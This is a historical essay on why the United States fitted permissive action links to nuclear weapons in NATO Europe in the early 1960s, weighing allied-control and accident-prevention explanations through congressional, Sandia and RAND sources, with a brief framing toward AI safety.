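# Why the United States put coded locks on nuclear weapons: restraining allies or preventing accidents, and the lesson for AI safety

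## American nuclear weapons in allied hands and the locks put on them

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Engineers at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory responsible for the electrical and mechanical parts of American nuclear weapons, built the first electromechanical ones at the start of the 1960s. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in the commands of NATO, the Western military alliance. Historians and engineers still disagree about which danger the locks were meant to guard against.

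Defence and intelligence agencies might adopt AI safety measures more readily if the measures also helped them decide who may use a system and how. The locks look like a precedent because the armed forces resisted a restraint on their most powerful weapons and then tolerated it. Whether they are a good precedent depends on why the government wanted them.

### Warheads for allied forces

In the first years after the Second World War, the United States had few nuclear weapons and kept them from all armed forces, including its own. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody, meaning legal and physical possession, to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The stockpile grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to 12,305 in 1959, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). Over the same years, presidents transferred custody of all the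 weapons at Army, Navy and Air Force sites from the Commission to the military. Officials used the term "dispersal" for the spreading of weapons among many bases and units.

The United States soon began placing nuclear weapons with allied units too. NATO members had failed to raise the conventional forces they had promised, and from late 1954 American policy was to make up the difference with nuclear weapons. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched its first Sputnik satellite, NATO's heads of government met in Paris and agreed to set up stocks of American warheads in Europe for allied use in war. The ally provided the aircraft or missile unit, its crew, the storage site and the outer guard, while the United States provided the warhead and a detachment of troops to keep custody of it. In war, the detachment would release the warhead when ordered, and an allied crew, such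 as a West German or Turkish one, would deliver it.

The Atomic Energy Act, as Congress rewrote it in 1954 and amended it in 1958, allowed much of this. Section 91c let the president authorize the transfer of non-nuclear weapon parts to allies. Section 144b let the Defense Department share secret information that allied forces needed for planning and training. Section 123 required such agreements to be submitted to Congress, whose two houses had sixty days to reject them. Section 92 barred anyone, including foreign governments, from possessing an American atomic weapon. An ally could therefore own a missile and learn to use its warhead, but the United States had to keep possession of the warhead.

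The Act refers to "possession" of nuclear weapons and never uses the word "custody." Secretary of State John Foster Dulles used "custody" in his 1957 offer to the allies, and NATO's military headquarters then defined it to mean that getting at a weapon, or at information about it, without U.S. authorization would take an act of force. Nobody specified how much force, so read literally, the definition could be met by one sentry with a rifle. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear weapons, objected to replacing "possession" with "custody."

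### Custody on a quick reaction alert base

The strength of American custody in practice depended on how quickly a weapon had to be ready to fire. Custody was solid for weapons that could be readied slowly. In peacetime the Honest John, a short-range artillery rocket, was stored apart from its warhead. In a crisis a senior American commander could allow the two to be joined, but the American custodian still held back a part the warhead needed to explode, which was the capsule of fissile material in older designs and an arming plug in newer ones. He inserted it only after receiving and authenticating the order to fire. The Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile, was of little use unless some missiles sat on their launchers with warheads attached, so its custodians kept the arming plug and the motor igniters and controlled the firing console.

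This was harder with fighter-bombers and longer-range missiles. In January 1960 the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the American general at the head of NATO's forces, decided to put allied strike units on quick reaction alert, which meant keeping aircraft or missiles armed with nuclear weapons and ready to launch within minutes. The procedures were in force by July. Allies he thought capable kept two aircraft in each squadron ready to launch within fifteen minutes. The rules required an American custodian to keep the bombs under his control until the Supreme Commander released them. For the Thor and Jupiter, missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from bases in Europe, holding back a part of the warhead would have taken too much time. The United States instead relied for custody on an agreement between governments and a launch procedure that required both an American officer's key and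 the ally's.

A change in bomb design had meanwhile removed the strongest safeguard. Until the mid-1950s, the fissile core sat in a capsule that the Atomic Energy Commission could store separately from the rest of the bomb. Stevens, who spent three decades at Sandia, much of it on weapon safety, describes this separation in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) as an absolute control, whereas every later safeguard was a matter of probability. The "sealed-pit" weapons that entered the stockpile from 1957 had the core built in at the factory, so a bomb on an alert aircraft contained everything it needed for a nuclear explosion. During the debate over the 1958 amendments, defense officials had assured Congress that the nuclear components would stay separate from the aircraft or missile, which was impossible with sealed-pit bombs on alert.

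Officials in Washington disagreed about whether the alert aircraft broke the law. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, thought the United States lost exclusive custody as soon as a crew loaded the bomb onto an allied aircraft. He proposed legislation that would openly permit joint possession, subject to the approval of Congress. Representative Chet Holifield, also of the Joint Committee, thought the United States kept custody while the aircraft was on the ground and lost it at takeoff. The Defense and State Departments held that a guarded aircraft on the ground satisfied the law, and that the president could let it take off with its bomb once an attack was imminent.

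The disagreement was partly about words, but it was also practical. The Department of Defense required the custodian to hold back an essential part of the weapon whenever he could do so "without gross violation of the principle of military readiness". This meant the department had already chosen speed over custody where the two conflicted.

### How an early lock worked

A coded lock offered a way around the conflict. An allied squadron could keep a bomb mounted on its aircraft but could not set it off without a code that Americans held.

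The crudest version was a mechanical combination lock fitted over the socket for the arming plug, so that no one could insert the plug without the combination. Other versions blocked an electrical circuit or filled the space where a firing component had to go. The earliest locks had three-digit combinations, but later ones had more digits so that two people could each learn half.

The electromechanical lock worked inside the weapon. An implosion bomb goes off when a bank of capacitors, charged in the last stage of arming, discharges into detonators around a shell of high explosive, and the shell crushes the fissile core. Unless the capacitors charge, they cannot fire the detonators. In January 1961 Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described in a memo how a small coded receiver could keep them from charging. The receiver would be hard to reach without taking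 the weapon apart, and a cable would connect it to a socket near the outside. Its output switch would keep the arming circuits disconnected until the right coded signal came through the socket. The switch would then close, and arming could proceed as usual.

Depending on the weapon, the switch broke either the circuit that fed the high-voltage safety switch or the input to the converter that stepped up the battery voltage. Breaking the circuit this far upstream kept the device small. A lock on the wires to the detonators would have needed a switch for each detonation point, and the Mark 5 bomb had 92 of them.

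To unlock the early version that Agnew showed to the Joint Committee, a two-man custodial team plugged a decoder into the weapon and turned knobs to enter four digits, of which each man knew two. The switch then took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock. It used no cryptography, and a thief with tools, drawings and time could wire around it. Its main protection was that he would have to dig into the weapon to reach it. Later locks were harder to guess and bypass, and easier to manage in large numbers.

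| Lock | Code length | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 or 5 | Later versions let two people hold half the combination each |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; the crew enters the code with a portable device |
| Category B | 4 digits | Aircrew can enter the code from the cockpit; crews can check the code, relock the weapon and change the code |
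| Category C | 6 digits | Too many wrong codes lock the weapon out |
| Category D | 6 digits | Several codes per weapon, so that one message can unlock a chosen group; separate codes for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Repeated wrong codes disable the weapon as well as locking it |

The boundaries are less tidy than the letters suggest. Some late Category B locks already limited the number of tries, for instance.

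### Use control and accident prevention

Use control covers measures to stop people, such as the squadron holding a weapon, from deliberately using it without authority. It is distinct from accident prevention, which covers measures to stop a weapon from detonating because of fire, a crash, an electrical fault or human error.

Suppose an allied pilot on alert takes off on his own government's order, flies the planned route and drops his bomb. Every part of the weapon works as intended, and a sensor that checks for a normal release and fall detects one. Only a use control can stop him, such as a lock that needs a code he does not have.

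Stevens saw the opposite kind of case as an Army officer in 1952 or 1953. During a drill with a practice warhead, a technician saw an abnormal reading on his tester, thought battery power had arrived too early, and pulled out the arming plug to make the weapon safe. Pulling the plug fired the detonators. The practice warhead's explosive was inert, but a real warhead's hundreds of pounds of explosive would have gone off and killed the crew. Preventing such an accident required a better circuit, because the technician was authorized to work on the warhead and, in a real preparation for a strike, his team would have had any code it needed.

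Stevens reports that the PAL programme kept its hardware and procedures carefully separate from those for safety against accidents. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a manual on weapon system safety, states as a rule that use control and safety are "inseparable". This is compatible with the separation Stevens describes, because the rule requires engineers to check any use-control design against the safety requirements. The check makes sense, since a new component in an arming circuit can introduce faults. Use control in the manual includes procedures as well as locks. NATO commanders send the mission order to the allied unit, American commanders send a separate order to the American custodians, and the custodians hand over the weapon only when valid orders have come through both channels.

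### Always and never

The armed forces wanted a nuclear weapon that would always work when the proper authority ordered it and would never work otherwise. Engineers expressed both demands as probabilities. In the 1940s, when there was material for only a few bombs, Los Alamos aimed for less than one dud in 50,000 uses. A review in the early 1950s relaxed that to one in 100. For accidents, by Stevens's account, the limit for a sealed-pit weapon came to be one nuclear detonation in a million exposures to an accident, where a detonation meant anything above the force of four pounds of TNT. The earliest sealed-pit weapons had looser requirements, between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000.

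These demands conflict in a weapon's design. Duplicate parts, wired so that either can do the job, make the weapon more likely to fire. Designers make it less likely to fire by adding barriers in series, all of which have to open, and a coded lock is one more of these barriers.

A coded lock makes a weapon less likely to work when ordered. Suppose the weapon works with probability *r* without a lock, the lock jams with probability *j*, and the code fails to reach the crew in time with probability *c*. If these failures are independent, the locked weapon works with probability *r*(1 − *j*)(1 − *c*). The lock also reduces the chance of an unauthorized firing from *u* to *ub*, where *b* is the chance that the would-be user obtains the code or bypasses the lock. Distributing the code widely lowers *c* but raises *b*, while keeping it at a few headquarters, which an enemy could destroy, has the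 opposite effect.

Officers feared that a lock would jam or that the code would be missing when they needed it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. Their argument was reasonable for an individual weapon but is less clearly right for a whole force. It leaves out the fact that commanders who trust the locks can spread weapons over more bases, where a surprise attack will destroy fewer of them.

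### Invention and adoption

Three explanations compete for why the United States adopted the locks. The allied-control explanation is that it mainly wanted to stop allied forces from using American warheads. The safety explanation is that it mainly wanted to prevent accidental detonation and firing by unbalanced or mistaken individuals. The presidential-control explanation is that it mainly wanted to keep American commanders from firing without the president's order. The safety explanation covers more than accidents, because deliberate firing by an unbalanced sergeant is a use-control problem.

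All three claims are about why the coded switch was adopted, and the reason engineers invented it could well be different. It began as a safety part. By 1960 Sandia was fitting warheads with environmental sensing devices, switches that closed only when they registered the motion of a real flight, so that a handling mistake on the ground could not arm the weapon. Soldiers place demolition charges by hand, so those weapons have no flight to register. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon could close, and the pulses could take the place of the missing flight motion.

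Two of his colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, described this work to Agnew in a routine briefing in 1960. In December Agnew travelled to Europe as scientific adviser to the Joint Committee, which was inspecting NATO bases. On his return he connected the briefing with the inspection and realized that a switch requiring a coded signal could also control who could use a weapon.

Stevens took no part in these events and wrote about them some forty years later, using documents and conversations with people involved. His account is still better evidence on the lock's origin than the single line under 1960 in Sandia National Laboratories' *75th History Highlights* (2024), which gives the new lock's purpose as preventing unauthorized use. The lock became known for that purpose, and a compiler looking back would naturally attach it to the year of the invention. The two sources agree on the date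 of the invention, which was before Kennedy's presidency.

The engineers first called their switch a Prescribed Action Link. During the Pentagon studies of 1961, the armed services insisted on "Permissive" instead. Stevens connects the new word to the arguments civilian and military officials were then having over control of the weapons.

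## The case that the locks were meant to restrain allies

The case that the locks were meant to restrain allies starts with weak American custody of the nuclear weapons on alert runways. In late 1960, on at least one base, that custody consisted of one young soldier with a rifle.

Stein and Feaver, in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), trace the locks to the congressional inspection of NATO bases that Agnew joined. By their account, the inspectors found American control of the forward weapons "inadequate and possibly illegal" and were most disturbed by what they saw in West Germany and Turkey. Stein and Feaver warn that "the exact details are hazy".

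*Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, a set of lecture slides by the computer security researcher Steven Bellovin (2004), lists the people the locks are supposed to stop: enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies. Next to allies, Bellovin writes "The original motivation". He argues that Washington feared a Soviet armoured invasion but could not politically keep an army in Europe large enough to stop one, so it gave nuclear weapons to allies it did not fully trust. Congress then pressed for firmer control, and Kennedy ordered the locks. Bellovin says he never held a security clearance, and he based his conclusion on library research and declassified papers, not first-hand knowledge.

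Several points support this explanation. The locks came soon after the alert procedures. Kennedy's order of June 1962 covered weapons in NATO commands, where allies handled American warheads, but not those of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range nuclear force, where a lock against disobedient American generals would have mattered most. A device meant only to keep a bomb safe in a fire or a crash would not have needed a secret code.

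### The inspection of 1960

Five members of the Joint Committee toured the bases in November and December 1960. Holifield, who was about to succeed Anderson as chairman, led Senator Wallace Bennett and Representatives Craig Hosmer, Wayne Aspinall and Jack Westland. An Atomic Energy commissioner, a member of the Commission's staff, and Agnew went with them. They visited fifteen nuclear weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, according to an appraisal of their findings by the State Department's Office of Special Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy Matters (1961).

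The committee had been quarrelling with the Defense Department about custody since before the trip. James Ramey, its staff director, complained in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the department had told the committee about the two-key arrangement for the Thor and Jupiter missiles only when asked. The department then kept the arrangement officially secret while newspapers printed photographs of the keys. Committee members had assured the rest of Congress in 1958 that American weapons would stay in American hands, and Ramey thought the department had left them unable to honor that assurance. The staff was already planning a study of whether certain "fictions" about custody now extended to foreign countries.

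State Department officials who read the finished report were suspicious of it for this reason, and wrote that the committee's members had found "what many of them hoped to find". That is a fair warning about the members' motives, but it doesn't show that the committee got its facts wrong. The Defense Department disputed the committee's reading of the law but not its description of the alert aircraft.

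The members also found problems unrelated to allied loyalty. At one base, the Americans depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach General Lauris Norstad, the Supreme Commander, in Paris. Orders to release the weapons or hold them back would have come over those lines.

The members sent their report to President Kennedy in February 1961, a few weeks after he took office. In its own history, the Department of Defense calls the report a "cold scathing indictment" of the department. The members objected that nobody had told them about the alert decision when the Supreme Commander made it. They also objected that the executive branch had tied the allies into the nuclear programme through secret arrangements between military services that Congress had no chance to review. Like Anderson, they wanted the government to openly ask Congress to approve any joint possession of the weapons.

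Their practical recommendations included better protection against sabotage for the Jupiter missiles in Italy. They wanted the United States to drop its plan for five Jupiter sites in Turkey and offer Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, instead. They asked for at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, whatever the host government provided, and for measures to stop anyone from X-raying a warhead, which could have revealed its design. They also asked for more specialists to deal with accidents and for training manuals in the allied crews' own languages.

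Accounts differ on exactly what the members recommended about locks. State Department officials, writing at the time, described a proposal for new ways of arming and disarming weapons that would prevent misuse. Holifield said in 1962 that the report had recommended electronic devices to improve custody "as well as to improve command and control". The Defense Department's historians wrote in 1978 that the members had asked for a permissive action link on all weapons in NATO Europe. This must be a paraphrase, since the device did not yet have that name. But if it is right in substance, the committee at first asked for locks on American units' weapons in Europe as well as on those set aside for allies, whereas Holifield later said it had wanted something narrower.

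The committee's members offered the new administration six possible arrangements to discuss, so they did not simply want to keep allies away from the weapons. The arrangements ranged from complete American possession to transferring weapons to individual NATO countries on terms that would vary by country. State Department officials noticed that the committee also worried that the alliance might hinder the United States if it decided to use weapons alone.

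### Agnew and the guard

A conversation between Agnew and an American guard has become the standard illustration of the problem. In Stein and Feaver's version, an aircraft on alert stood on a German runway with bombs loaded and a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old guard with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off, the guard said he would shoot the pilot. Agnew told him to shoot the bomb. The advice makes some sense because an air force can replace a dead pilot more easily than a wrecked bomb.

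Agnew told the story himself in an October 2005 interview with the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project. He remembered four aircraft with Mark 7 bombs slung under them, ready to go within five minutes. "The Belgians had them," he said, and so did the Germans, and "that's where I got upset". He had asked a guard of eighteen or nineteen what he was supposed to do, and the guard replied that he was guarding the weapon. Agnew then asked what would happen if the four pilots came out and got into their aircraft, and whether the guard was going to shoot something. In this telling the guard gives no answer and Agnew gives no advice, saying only that the situation was obviously ridiculous.

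So the most memorable line in the story is missing from its main figure's own account. He may well have told it elsewhere, and his memory was inexact after forty-five years. He dated the events anywhere from 1958 to 1960 and got the name of the aircraft wrong. The two versions agree on the main point, that one young American with a rifle was guarding armed bombs on German aircraft.

The evidence that Turkish aircraft had nuclear bombs on alert in 1960 is weaker. Agnew did not mention them in this part of the interview. In the spring of 1962, Kennedy let deliveries of warheads for allied forces resume, except for nuclear weapons for Turkish strike aircraft. The order of April 1962 delayed only "further dispersal" of bombs to an air force whose name the censors removed. If that air force was Turkey's, some bombs were probably there already, so the exception may not mean that the Turks had none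 on alert in 1960.

The interviewer asked Agnew whether he had not wanted the Germans to have the weapons. Agnew began to say that he hadn't wanted anybody to have them, then said instead that the bombs were American and nothing prevented the pilots from taking off. A moment later he called the airfield "the enemy base", which clearly reflects wartime feeling. But his argument for the lock would have applied equally to a Belgian airfield, and nobody in Washington seems to have worried about Belgium.

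The story also fits more than one explanation of the locks. In Stein and Feaver's version, the pilot might take off on an order from the German command that bypassed the Americans, or from "personal caprice". The first danger is a disloyal ally, while the second is an unbalanced individual who happens to be foreign, which belongs to the safety explanation. A lock guards against both, so we cannot tell from the story which danger worried its witnesses more. By 2005 Agnew himself leaned towards the danger from individuals. He wanted to offer the technology to India and Pakistan because, he said, a head of government there does not really have the bomb, since "some sergeant has it".

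After the trip, Ramey arranged for Agnew and Cotter to demonstrate a prototype to the Joint Committee. The prototype did not work properly, and in rehearsal the green light would come on after Agnew had announced the red one. So at the hearing he let Cotter operate the device first, waited to see which light appeared, and then explained to the members what it meant.

### What Holifield told Lemnitzer

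The committee stated its purpose most clearly on 18 September 1962, three months after Kennedy's order, in a closed session with General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Lemnitzer was about to leave for Paris to succeed Norstad, and the members wanted him to hear their views first. The transcript, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) classified as secret, is unusually good evidence for what Lemnitzer said because he corrected it himself the following month.

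Holifield recalled the 1960 tour. He said the United States had technical custody of the weapons but had, for all practical purposes, turned them over to friendly nations, and "it was just a token custody on our part". Some of those nations had governments that were unstable or strongly infiltrated by Communists, he said, and the members thought this created an unnecessary risk of espionage and sabotage. He said the device Agnew then proposed would protect against seizure of the weapons "or a Colonel's Revolt".

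Holifield then complained about what the government had done with the idea. The committee had wanted the link used "in a discriminatory way", meaning selectively, and not as a "fail safe type of thing". He didn't explain the second phrase. The Air Force used "fail safe" for the procedure by which bombers turned back unless they received a positive order to attack, so he was probably ruling out a general safeguard against starting a war by mistake. He wanted protection against saboteurs and spies. In his view, a lock on weapons aboard American ships, or otherwise wholly in American hands, would only cause obstruction and delay.

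Lemnitzer agreed with nearly all of this. The Joint Chiefs accepted that the link was useful in certain areas, and the misuse he mentioned was "by other nationals". He opposed rushing to fit it to weapons that no foreigner could reach. Like other officers, he feared that the code would not get through in a nuclear war, and he warned that the country could in effect disarm itself.

Taken at face value, this exchange is about the strongest evidence there could be for the allied-control explanation. The chairman of the committee that promoted the locks told the country's most senior officer that they were for weapons in allied hands, and the officer agreed. But both men were arguing against locks on purely American weapons, so each had a reason to define the locks' purpose in a way that excluded those weapons. Holifield was also describing the worries of 1960 almost two years later, after further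 political events in Europe, including the April 1961 revolt in which French generals seized Algiers. His account would be stronger evidence if the committee had made the same distinction in February 1961, but the Defense Department's summary of the committee's report suggests that it had not.

Parts of the session fit the explanation less well. Holifield was pleased that the armed forces now took more care in choosing American custodians and checked their emotional stability. The committee had criticized them over this after the 1960 tour, so members had worried about the Americans guarding the bombs as well as about foreign officers.

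Holifield went directly from the locks to another dispute, over what he called uniformity. Officials at the White House and in the State and Defense Departments kept telling the committee that the United States had to treat NATO's nuclear forces alike. For instance, after deciding not to give two-stage weapons, the more powerful thermonuclear type, to allied units on quick reaction alert, they also took them off American units on alert. Holifield thought this was absurd. He believed each ally should receive what suited its abilities, and that giving a submarine to England did not require giving one to Italy.

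This could explain why American forces in NATO also received locks, which is otherwise a difficulty for the allied-control explanation. A government that wanted locks on German and Turkish bombs might also put them on its own bombs in the same theatre to avoid insulting its allies. This is an inference, because Holifield's example concerned types of bomb and he did not explicitly apply it to locks. But he raised uniformity immediately after complaining that the locks had spread too far.

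### Which allies Washington distrusted

People who agree that the locks were aimed at allies disagree about which ones.

| Who | When | Allies named | Worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee's report, and Holifield | Early 1961 | Italy, Turkey | Unstable politics, possible coups, vulnerable missile sites |
| Senator John Pastore | May 1962 | West Germany | Whether sending more warheads was at bottom a German problem |
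| Holifield | September 1962 | France | Chaos if de Gaulle died, Communists in the civil service |
| Stein and Feaver | 1987 | West Germany, Turkey | Loaded alert aircraft with one American guard |
| Bellovin | 2004 | Germany, France, Greece, Turkey | General distrust, and Greek–Turkish hostility |
| Agnew | 2005 | Belgium, West Germany | Loaded alert aircraft with one American guard |

In 1961 the committee worried mostly that allied governments might fall. In January Holifield asked the outgoing Eisenhower administration not to send Congress a nuclear cooperation agreement with Italy, citing possible coups and a shortage of American custodians among his reasons. Eisenhower sent it anyway. Turkish army officers had overthrown their country's elected government in May 1960, so a colonels' revolt was a realistic risk. The State Department officials who read the committee's report thought it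 assumed that only Britain could be relied on to host land-based weapons.

France was the main worry by September 1962. Gunmen had fired on President de Gaulle's car a few weeks earlier, and Holifield had read that one bullet passed within inches of de Gaulle's head. He thought de Gaulle was holding the country together almost by force of personality, and that if he died, someone in sympathy with the Communists or the Algerian terrorists might take over. Germany, Holifield said, was "in a more stable position" politically and militarily. He was discussing whether to give France nuclear information and submarine designs, not which allies needed locks. Still, his comparison is hard to reconcile with the view that the committee feared West Germany most. West Germany had also banned its Communist Party in 1956, so Holifield's remark about Communist infiltration fits Italy and France much better.

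Pastore's question doesn't help the case much either. He put it to officials who were explaining why deliveries of warheads to allies would resume, and a State Department official told him that the problem was really NATO-wide. Bellovin includes Greece and Turkey because of their 1974 confrontation, which nobody in 1962 could have had in mind. He illustrates distrust of the Germans with a song by the satirist Tom Lehrer about a German finger on the nuclear button. Lehrer wrote it about a proposed NATO nuclear fleet after Kennedy had ordered the locks, so it is evidence of a mood rather than of Kennedy's reasons.

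The two sets of names make more sense as responses to different fears. People worried that rebels or infiltrators would seize a base would name Italy, Turkey and France, while people worried that an ally's lawful government would use the weapons for its own ends would name West Germany, a strong state with a grievance against the Soviet Union. The documents from 1961 and 1962 contain much stronger evidence of the first fear than of the second. Later accounts that put West Germany first seem to rely heavily on Agnew's story about the runway.

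### What the allied governments asked for

When American nuclear weapons first arrived in West Germany and Italy in the 1950s, officials in Bonn and Rome did not object or ask when or how the United States might use them, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, a collection of declassified records published by the National Security Archive, a nongovernmental research group.

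The Italian government later became more demanding and wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on Italian territory, a phrase quoted by the National Security Archive. In a cable from Rome, American ambassador Reinhardt assumed the Italians had heard that Norstad was willing to settle on a "consent for use" agreement and a rough figure for the number of weapons. He hoped that early agreement on such points would make Italy more accommodating about costs.

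Italy had asked for a way to stop the Americans from firing a weapon from Italy, but a lock with an American code restrained only the Italians. A lock could have served both governments if each had held half the code, much as each held a key to the Jupiter missile, but the American officials who discussed the device wanted sole control.

The Turkish record is thinner. The National Security Archive reports that it was sometimes unclear who controlled the weapons there until the Kennedy administration tightened the arrangements, and that American instructors had trouble teaching nuclear weapon systems to crews who did not speak English. When Washington proposed removing the Jupiter missiles altogether, Turkey's defence minister worried about his country's confidence in the United States, and his Italian counterpart, Giulio Andreotti, called the removal a "graphic step backward", according to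 the Archive. Both governments had treated the missiles as proof of an American commitment. Neither minister was discussing locks, but their reactions help explain why American officials preferred hiding a device inside a weapon to taking the weapon away.

The officials were also reluctant to publicize the problem that the locks would solve. In May 1962 a staff member of the Joint Committee asked whether the government would publish its concept of custody for alert aircraft. Officials answered that it had done so in general terms, and that anything more specific would be undesirable at least until the permissive link had made American custody "more effective". None of these records shows an allied government asking for the locks or protesting against them.

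### From the committee's motive to the president's

The Joint Committee could recommend a lock, but only the president could order one, and Kennedy might have done so for different reasons. The best evidence against that possibility is what his administration did before June 1962.

In May 1961 Kennedy approved Eisenhower's last plan for dispersing nuclear weapons, except for the additional weapons meant for allied forces. Deliveries for American forces went ahead. A task force under General Earle Partridge then examined control of the weapons in Europe. It found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate and recommended steps to prevent the seizure of those assigned to allied forces, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), a repost of National Security Archive material. In March 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told Kennedy that the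 department was urgently developing a permissive link for weapons dispersed to support allied forces. Kennedy's order of 10 April let deliveries of those weapons resume and directed the Atomic Energy Commission to produce the links "to increase custodial control" of them, as quoted in the Department of Defense's history. The wording strongly suggests that this order, at least, was meant to restrain allies.

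The White House also had a legal reason to want locks, because the law banned foreign possession of the weapons. Kennedy wondered whether American control of them "actually conformed to law", according to a passage quoted by the National Security Archive. A president who fully trusted the West German government could still need a lock to comply with the ban, so some of what looks like distrust of allies may have been an effort to meet the law's requirements.

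The administration's conduct also shows that it did not seriously expect an ally to seize the weapons, because it planned to triple their number before installing the locks. The *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) contains the minutes of the meeting on 1 May 1962 at which officials explained the new deliveries. About 500 warheads had gone to Europe for allied forces before the pause, and the new plan would bring the total to roughly 1,580 by July. When Holifield asked about the locks, Gilpatric told him that the government would not install them before the warheads went out. Gilpatric was more afraid that allies would accuse the United States of bad faith if it sold them missiles and aircraft and then withheld the warheads. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, feared that NATO would break up into a series of national nuclear forces.

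On this evidence, the locks were part of a bargain about dispersal. They let the administration keep its promises to the allies while telling Congress, and itself, that American custody of the weapons would soon be real. Agnew recalled that John Stevenson, an Air Force general, liked the locks because they let him disperse his weapons.

By the summer, the committee and the president differed over which weapons should have locks. Kennedy's June order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), covered the weapons of both American and allied forces in NATO commands, which was more than Holifield said he had wanted. A concern for uniformity could explain some of that. But the National Security Archive also quotes two dangers that officials wanted the locks to prevent: "an ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one". The second danger applied to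 American forces as well as allied ones.

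## The case that the locks were meant to prevent accidents and unauthorized firing

In October 1958, Fred Iklé proposed locking nuclear weapons in a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the Air Force. He was worried about accidents and unbalanced individuals. Allied squadrons did not yet keep American bombs on quick reaction alert, and the Joint Committee would not tour the alert runways that disturbed it until two years later. If officials in Washington adopted the locks for Iklé's reasons, the quarrel over allied custody only prompted them to adopt a measure that safety specialists already wanted.

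### Iklé's study

In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Iklé (1958) addressed both the danger of a weapon going off by mistake and the danger of a person setting one off without orders. He proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and using environmental sensing devices more widely. Stevens quotes his phrase "some form of lock sealed inside the warhead" and considers it perhaps the first conception of the permissive action link. Iklé examined hardware at Sandia during this period. Stevens also partly credits him for the Human Reliability Program, which the armed forces use to screen people in jobs critical to safety.

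Iklé later explained his reasoning in a passage that appears in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* (2005). He wrote that deterrence can ward off a deliberate attack but cannot prevent an accident or dissuade a madman. In the 1950s, a single airman sometimes had access to a weapon and could have set it off alone. Iklé therefore wanted coded locks and two people in charge of every critical control. Most of his remedies restrain people and do little about faulty circuits, which suggests he thought human acts were the greater danger.

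He also recalled that General Curtis LeMay, then the second most senior officer in the Air Force, had ordered "a blizzard of actions" to carry out every one of his recommendations. This can't be right about coded locks, because engineers had no coded switch until 1960 and Kennedy's 1962 order left out the Strategic Air Command's weapons. LeMay may well have sped up the other measures. In 1959 the command began fitting its bombers with an extra cockpit switch, set apart from the main arming controls, so that a second crew member had to confirm the intention to release a nuclear bomb.

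Sandia's engineers were already working on related problems. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group reviewed the warhead for the first American long-range missiles. The group's officers warned that anyone who knew the circuits and had some equipment, a little time and the intent could detonate the warhead at full force. They said the same was true of every other warhead they had investigated, and that guards were the main protection. Bob Peurifoy, the Sandia engineer responsible for the warhead's electrical system, did not want to depend on guards. He had Stevens put motion-sensing switches in the arming lines, and Sandia supplied kits for the change by August 1959. Although the officers had warned about deliberate detonation, the switches, by Stevens's account, guarded against friendly troops who might arm the warhead unintentionally while handling it.

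Before the committee left for Europe, people were also worrying publicly about what a lone individual might do. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, complained that novelists had described how an accidental war might start more explicitly than analysts had. He mentioned that one possibility already being discussed was that an air force's personnel screening might miss "the mischievous psychotic".

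### Four hazards under one word

By 1960 the Defense Department officially counted deliberate unauthorized firing as a safety problem. Its June 1960 directive on safety studies required "positive measures" to keep a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear explosion, to prevent inadvertent arming, launching, firing or release, and to prevent deliberate arming or firing without a valid order. Stevens thinks the last requirement matches Iklé's main concern. The department issued the directive about five months before the Joint Committee's tour, so the tour cannot have prompted it.

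The weapons laboratories used the word "safety" just as broadly. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) divided "nuclear safety hazards" into four groups. Del Olson, Sandia's chief manager for nuclear safety, drafted the report and Stevens finished it, according to the National Security Archive.

| Hazard | What it covered | The engineers' assessment in October 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous malfunction | Safety and arming devices operate by themselves, or parts that are safe separately interact dangerously | Extremely unlikely compared with the other hazards |
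| Malfunction caused by the environment | Fire, shock, crushing, radio energy, stray electrical currents | Relatively unlikely, but never negligible |
| Accidental human act | A wrong cable connection, a brush against a switch, testing with improvised equipment | Increasingly important, because human behavior was the least understood major factor |
| Deliberate unauthorized act | Firing by a misinformed crew, a saboteur, a psychotic, or whoever takes over weapons deployed with foreign forces | Existing safeguards not necessarily as effective; much more design work needed |

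Two of these groups included worries about allies. Under accidental acts, the engineers wrote that language barriers could cause misunderstandings in training and that foreign crews might react to an unusual situation in ways Americans did not expect. Under deliberate acts, they listed the seizure of American weapons by others, along with sabotage and psychosis.

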